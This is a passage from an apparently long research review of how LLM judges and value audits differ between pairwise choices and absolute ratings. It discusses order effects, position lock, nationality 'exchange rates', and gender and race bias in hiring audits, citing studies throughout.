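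These results count against a general rule that comparison exaggerates differences, but they don't show that ratings would have separated the same passages more clearly. On the four-grade scale, the judges rated 45% to 67% of passages above the human grade and 5% to 12% below it. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the two passages in a pair got the same rating.

### When ratings and choices contradict each other

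The most direct way to compare the methods is to collect ratings and choices for the same answers and count how often they disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did this early on in *Peering Through Preferences*, with GPT-3.5 judging 42,000 pairs of answers and people judging 500. They report that ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs for both GPT-3.5 and people, but in most of these cases one method gave a tie and the other a preference.

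| Ratings and choice | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, choice names a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Ratings differ, choice is "equal" | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Only the second row looks like amplification. In the third row, the comparison removed a difference present in the ratings, which happened about two thirds as often as the second-row result. For GPT-3.5, "equal" includes pairs on which its verdict changed with the order, so some of the third-row cases are order effects.

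When both methods named a winner, they named opposite winners in 38% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 34% for people, though these reversals were a small share of all pairs. Noise probably caused many of them, because the answers all came from the same model and were often close in quality. People agreed with the majority choice of three others only 63% of the time, with partial credit for ties. Measuring how much disagreement the change of method adds would require subtracting the disagreement between two repeats of the same method.

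Some reversals may occur because people weigh criteria differently when rating answers than when comparing them. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers separately penalised the dense one for not following the instructions. The abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people rate denser answers higher but prefer accurate ones when comparing, so neither pattern should be treated as a rule.

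In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer judges on about 10,800 pairs of answers and counted how often each judge's ratings contradicted its side-by-side choices. With ratings on a five-point scale, the two conflicted in 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o, 30% for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Llama-3.2-3B. The abstract describes these conflicts as lower-rated answers winning comparisons, but the formula also counts every pair where only one method gives a tie.

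Switching to probability-weighted scores on a 100-point scale reduced the conflicts by 5 to 8 percentage points, to between 15% and 29%. Coarse scores therefore caused some of the conflicts, but not most. *TrustJudge* doesn't separate the remaining conflicts into ties and reversals, so they could come from noise, ties in the comparisons or a real change in what the judge favours.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Then no set of single scores could match all its choices. Wang, Song and colleagues found contradictions of this kind, or similar ones involving ties, in 7% to 32% of groups of four answers. Most involved ties, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. That can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. When the researchers added the judge's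 probabilities from both orders of the answers before choosing a verdict, the rate fell to between 2% and 8%.

In the speech experiments by Huo and colleagues, judges' ratings of individual clips were only weakly correlated with their side-by-side choices. When clips differed in how much content they contained, the correlation was 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.10 for SQ-LLM. A judge can therefore show an overall preference under both methods without favouring the same individual clips.

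### When the people who made the labels also compared

On Jeong and colleagues' ordinary pairs, pairwise choice agreed with human labels more often than absolute rating did. But the human labelers had also compared answers, and they may have leaned the same way as the judge.

Suppose the two answers in each of 100 pairs are equally good but one sounds more confident, and people who see them side by side pick the confident one in 70 of the pairs. A judge that always picks the confident answer agrees with 70% of the labels. A judge that correctly calls every pair a tie scores 50% if ties count as half right and 0% if they count as errors. The biased judge scores higher because the labels contain the same bias.

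A judge that often agrees with human side-by-side labels can help predict which answer people will prefer when they see both. This agreement doesn't show that the preferred answer is better, or that a user who saw only one answer would have noticed the difference.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a reward model trained on choices did better than one trained on ratings only when people evaluated the results by comparing answers. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 answers by the chatbot Alpaca-7B. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the model trained on ratings raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers separately, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively.

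Separate human ratings are also an imperfect standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which the same person rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The analysis attributes 57% of the inconsistencies to content that gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference, and 32% to reasonable criteria that conflicted. If people have no settled view of an answer, a judge can't be right or wrong about it in any useful sense.

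People can also give too little weight to things that matter. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors had much less influence on overall preference scores than some other kinds of error. Annotators also had trouble judging criteria separately. They reported more factual errors in answers that a model had written for a different question, although whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the question. A judge that closely imitates these scores would have the same weaknesses.

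Answer keys avoid the problem of shared taste, and the graded relevance labels that Yu and colleagues used at least don't come from side-by-side choices. For open-ended questions, researchers could give each person a single answer to use in a task and measure how well they do. If pairwise choices predicted those results better than weighted absolute ratings did, the extra decisiveness of comparison would reflect something useful to the reader.

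## Choosing between people and between countries

To find out what language models value, researchers ask them questions such as whether to save a person from Japan or a person from the United States. Unlike science questions with an answer key, these have no agreed right answer. When a model must choose, a preference just strong enough to break a tie can be reported in headlines as a firm value.

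### From binary choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They always presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's law that gives every outcome an average utility and its own amount of noise.

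To compare lives, they varied the number of people as well as the country. For each country they fitted the curve

utility = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives, a is how fast utility rises with that number, and b is the utility of a single life. An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues call such results morally concerning, and they note that the same model may deny any preference between countries if someone asks it outright. A cross-post of Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which uses a similar method, sums up the original finding as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones.

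A ratio of ten can reflect a weak preference, because it depends on a as well as on b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((difference in b) / a). The table gives two invented cases, both with a difference in b of 0.23, in units where the difference between two utilities has a standard deviation of 1.

| Value of a | Picks one life from the favoured country over one from the other | Picks two lives over one from the same country | Exchange rate |
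|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 76% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 53% | 10 |

The model favours one nationality equally in both rows. The exchange rate is ten in the second row because the number of lives barely affects the model's preferences, so it takes many extra lives to offset a slight leaning. Models can be that insensitive to amounts, at least when they rate them one at a time, as Marks and Vollberg found with sums of money. I'm not claiming that GPT-4o's curves were this flat, but the close fit that Mazeika and colleagues report for many of the curves doesn't rule it out, because a nearly flat curve can fit as closely as a steep one.

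The prompt also doesn't say that the people in the other option will die, so a model could take it as a question about which news is more welcome rather than a decision about whom to save.

### GPT-4o with a neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the country preferences came from the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis. They used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and a four-point scale with no neutral option. They tried every pair of countries in both orders, three times each, for 330 answers per scale.

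On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others, as Mazeika and colleagues had also found. The order of the options can't explain these differences, because each country appeared equally often in both positions.

The two teams therefore found similar results under forced choice but interpret them differently. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such outputs in response to the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the pattern across many choices as a value system that a direct question can fail to reveal.

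Several results from Mazeika and colleagues suggest that forced choices reveal real preferences. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes produced cyclic preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles would be common if models settled every forced choice arbitrarily. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed highly correlated when the prompts were translated into six other languages, the question was reworded, the options were relabelled, or the question was placed within software logs. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Similarly, if a person claims to have no preference between two groups of applicants but picks from the same group whenever forced to choose, those choices are some evidence of a preference.

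Consistent preferences aren't necessarily strong, though. A model's preferences can be perfectly transitive even if it prefers Japan to the United States only slightly every time. "No preference" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that GPT-4o is indifferent, or that it has learned to refuse on principle to rank lives by nationality, whatever it would do under pressure.

Khan and colleagues also left part of the original claim untested, because they always put one life on each side. If nationality only broke ties, a model would pick the larger number whenever the numbers differed, and the exchange rates would be close to one. A rate of ten implies that nationality sometimes outweighed numbers, even if only because numbers counted for little. One could test this by keeping the neutral option and offering GPT-4o a choice between one Japanese life and five American ones. Choosing the five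 would suggest that the hierarchy is a tie-breaker, while the lack of a neutral option could not easily explain choosing the one. Answering "no preference" would also be odd, because it would mean that four extra lives made no difference.

Researchers can also collect both kinds of information at once. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds two answers to a set of moral dilemmas, "Equal" for actions that are equally valid and "Depends" for cases the model can't decide. It ranks the model's values using only the answers that pick an action, and separately reports how often the model did not pick one.

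### Order effects that counterbalancing hides

In a forced choice, a model can answer "B" both before and after the two options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have no other way to do so. In their example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns the repeated "A" into a 50–50 split, which seems right if the model finds the two options about equally attractive.

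*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, July 2026) showed that averaging over both label orders can make a model look neutral when it has failed to engage with the question. Won and colleagues posed 18 dilemmas to nine models, 40 times each, and swapped the labels in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 runs, a pattern they call *position lock*. Averaged over both orders, it chose each option exactly 50% of the time, as would a model with evenly balanced values.

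They then reran the three models that had looked most neutral, using connections that allowed more reasoning. The decisiveness index in the table is 0 if every dilemma averages 50–50 and 1 if the model always chooses the same option.

| Model and measure | Command-line tool or restricted client | Direct access, no reasoning | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, dilemmas locked | 61% | 39% | 22% |
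| Claude Opus 4.8, decisiveness | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, dilemmas locked | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, decisiveness | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, dilemmas locked | 100% | not available | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decisiveness | 0.06 | not available | 0.63 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the clearest case. Through the restricted client, its answers ignored the content of every dilemma, yet it would have appeared almost perfectly neutral in an audit of the averages alone. With reasoning enabled, it took a side in most dilemmas. Sonnet's starting figure of 9 locked dilemmas out of 18 is less certain, because Won and colleagues calculate that an indifferent model would look locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance, and Sonnet's figure isn't clearly above that.

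This doesn't refute the car example. GPT-4o's answers there changed sensibly with the price, so the lock probably marked near-indifference. But Mazeika and colleagues' more general evidence, that utilities predict a model's choices better after averaging over both orders, is weaker. Averaging would probably improve the predictions whatever caused the lock, because utilities assigned to outcomes can't represent a tendency to choose the letter A. Changing the stakes, as in the car example, is a better test.

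Won and colleagues don't treat the answers given with reasoning as the models' true values either. They recommend reporting the share of locked items next to any average, much as Norman and colleagues report a flip rate for judges. Position lock works against amplification, since it makes a model's forced choices look more neutral than they might be if the model reasoned about the options.

### The same choices inside a task

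Exchange rates would be more worrying if they held in the settings where people use models. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether they do, using five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more than 1.2 million paired choices. They posed each choice either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before they chose.

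Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same when the task changed, but rankings within a category varied a lot. The median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would move a model's exchange rate between two countries' lives from 10 in one task to about 4 or about 25 in another.

Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has cooler people and which is more democratic. For each model and trait, they compared the countries' results between every pair of tasks, and 37% of these comparisons showed a significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive. Asking the bare question, with no task around it, moved all five models towards richer countries compared with their own averages across tasks, so an audit that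 uses only the bare question will tend to overstate that leaning.

This fits a position between those of the two teams. The models have leanings that show up repeatedly under one format, and the order of broad categories is fairly robust. The size of a preference between two particular outcomes, which an exchange rate is meant to measure, is much less robust.

### Cover letters in two tones

Khan and colleagues' other experiment compares the two methods directly, on job applications. They had GPT-4o rewrite real cover letters for technology jobs, each in two opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, without changing the content or length. This gave 600 pairs with no correct answer, 100 for each of six cultural dimensions.

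Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the letters. Under comparative prompting, the model saw both letters and rated its preference on a five-point scale that included "No preference". Under absolute prompting, it rated how likely it was to select each letter, also on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues then subtracted one rating from the other, and converted the results of both methods to a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how much the average preference differed between the two methods, and how much it changed when the model had to give reasons first.

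| Cultural dimension | Comparative against absolute | With reasons against without |
|---|---|---|
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168 (p < 0.001) | 0.487 (p < 0.001) |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102 (p < 0.001) | 0.298 (not significant) |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076 (p < 0.01) | 0.283 (p < 0.001) |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 (not significant) | 0.770 (p < 0.001) |
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 (not significant) | 0.178 (not significant) |
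| Power distance | 0.025 (not significant) | 0.015 (not significant) |

The method made a significant difference on three of the six dimensions, and a modest one. Asking for reasons moved the average further on every dimension except power distance. (The formula in the paper would halve the difference between two equally large groups of ratings, while the explanation in words would not, so the largest effect of the method is either 0.17 or 0.34.)

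These figures are unsigned, so they show that the average preference changed but not whether it grew, shrank or switched sides. They can't count as evidence of amplification by themselves. Khan and colleagues also report that comparative ratings were more spread out, with more extreme negative values, while absolute ratings clustered around neutral. Some of this apparent amplification comes from the conversion. "Somewhat prefer" is one step from neutral on the comparative scale and counts as 0.5, but a one-point difference between two absolute ratings counts as only 0.25, because two ratings can differ by as much as four points. A model with the same slight preference under both methods could therefore score twice as high under comparison.

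### Hiring audits that used both methods

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again, so a model that ignored gender would choose women half the time. Over 70 professions and 30,690 usable decisions, the models chose women 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women significantly.

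Rozado also had the models score the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women again scored higher, but the standardised gap was only 0.09, and no single model showed a significant difference. He had expected this because he thought a bias may stay hidden until a model has to compare candidates.

The contrast is smaller than it sounds. Under Thurstone's law, choosing women 56.9% of the time corresponds to a standardised gap of about 0.17, while a gap of 0.09 would give women about 53.6% of the choices. Comparison may therefore have roughly doubled the standardised gap, but the gap began very small and remained small. Rozado's effect size for the choices, a Cohen's h of 0.28, compares the women's share with the men's. The two shares add up to 100%, so this counts the same preference twice. Comparing the women's share with 50% gives about 0.14.

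Rounding could explain part of the increase, but the effect of CV position would reduce it. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, more often than they chose the woman. They would reach 63.5% if they simply took the first candidate in 27% of decisions and were unaffected by position in the rest. Swapping the names would split that 27% evenly between men and women, so women would have won about 59% of the other decisions. The position lock that Won and colleagues describe could therefore be hiding some of the gender preference here.

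Rozado's design also covers a case missing from Bohnet and colleagues' experiment on human employers, in which the two candidates never had the same score. Qualifications in Rozado's design are equal on average, so comparison can't help by drawing attention to the better candidate, and the models still favour one gender.

According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), Bai and colleagues (2025) found that models which pass explicit tests of bias still show stereotypes when comparing two candidates. This is a warning against relying on explicit tests, but it is weak evidence about the effect of comparison itself. An explicit test of bias and a choice between candidates are different tasks, so the difference in results may have little to do with how many candidates the model sees.

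### Audits that score each application alone

Several recent audits found quite a lot of bias when models saw one application at a time, so bias does not appear only in comparisons. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked models to say yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant, using profiles that differed only in the name. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, used Japanese CVs and scores from 1 to 10. Keita and colleagues asked for a salary estimate. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, report experiments from a 2024 thesis in which models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 answered separate questions about hiring, qualifications and pay.

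| Audit | Models | Result when the model saw one application at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, race | 14 | From 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names to 3.01 in favour of Black-sounding names |
| Gao and colleagues, gender | 13 | From 1.92 points in favour of men to 5.80 in favour of women |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | 5 | Women 0.162 points higher out of 10, a standardised gap of 0.22 |
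| Keita and colleagues | 5 | Estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 7 | Women 14.46% more likely to be hired, but offered less pay by most models |

Setting Rozado's 56.9% beside these numbers does not show that comparison makes the bias bigger. Hoffstedde and colleagues' gap of 0.22 from separate scores is larger than the 0.17 implied by Rozado's paired choices, and more than twice his gap from separate scores. A reader who compared Rozado's paired result with Hoffstedde and colleagues' separate scores would conclude that comparison reduces bias.

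The choice of models alone could produce such a reversal. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' study, the gap ranged from a non-significant 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.38 for GPT-4o. In Gao and colleagues' study, the only model from 2023, GPT-3.5, favoured White-sounding names and men, while no model from 2024 or later significantly favoured either. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

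The two studies also used different applications. Rozado's CVs were synthetic, and in the main experiment only the name signalled gender. Keita and colleagues also varied pronouns and descriptions, for instance by calling men "decisive" and women "empathetic", so the adjectives explain part of their salary gap. Where they isolated a significant effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

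Changing the question can even reverse which group a model favors. In Gerszberg and colleagues' experiments, the same models that were more willing to hire women mostly offered them less money, and the models saw only one CV at a time throughout.

Even with the same model and applications, a gap in yes-or-no answers doesn't determine how often the model would choose each applicant in a side-by-side comparison. GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs. It answered yes only for the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only for the other applicant in 443. If it had to choose one applicant from every pair and split the tied pairs evenly, it would choose the applicant with the White-sounding name 51% of the time. If a slight preference decided every tied pair in that applicant's favor, the figure would be 98%.

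Which model ranks as more biased depends on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B had the larger gap, 3.01 points against GPT-3.5's 2.12, but it also treated the two applicants differently much more often. When its answers differed, it favoured the Black-sounding name about 60% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5 favoured the White-sounding name 68% of the time. Llama is therefore more biased by the size of the gap, but less biased by how consistently it favoured one group when its answers differed. Both measures come from showing the model one applicant at a time.

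Rozado's study is therefore more useful here than any comparison between audits, because it used the same CVs and the same 22 models under both methods. It would be even more useful with unrounded scores and a tie option.

### A third candidate who shouldn't matter

So far the model has chosen between two people, but a shortlist often has three. Suppose Alice has ten years of experience and a basic certificate, Bob has four years and an advanced degree, and Carol has eight years and the same certificate as Alice. Carol has less experience than Alice and no advantage over her, so an employer who could hire Alice has no reason to hire Carol. Carol's application also doesn't help show whether Alice is better than Bob. Yet when a third option like Carol is added, people often become more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it, in this case Alice. Psychologists call this the decoy effect.

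Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested language models for the decoy effect. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, a model acting as a recruiter showed the effect, and gender made it stronger.

An absolute rating avoids this problem because the model that rates Alice never sees Carol. The Bradley-Terry model, when extended to three or more options, assumes that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the others. The decoy effect violates this assumption. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to win before Carol is added, and Carol then wins 10% of the time, Alice and Bob should each win 45% of the time. With a decoy effect, Alice might win 55% and Bob 35%, even though their applications haven't changed.
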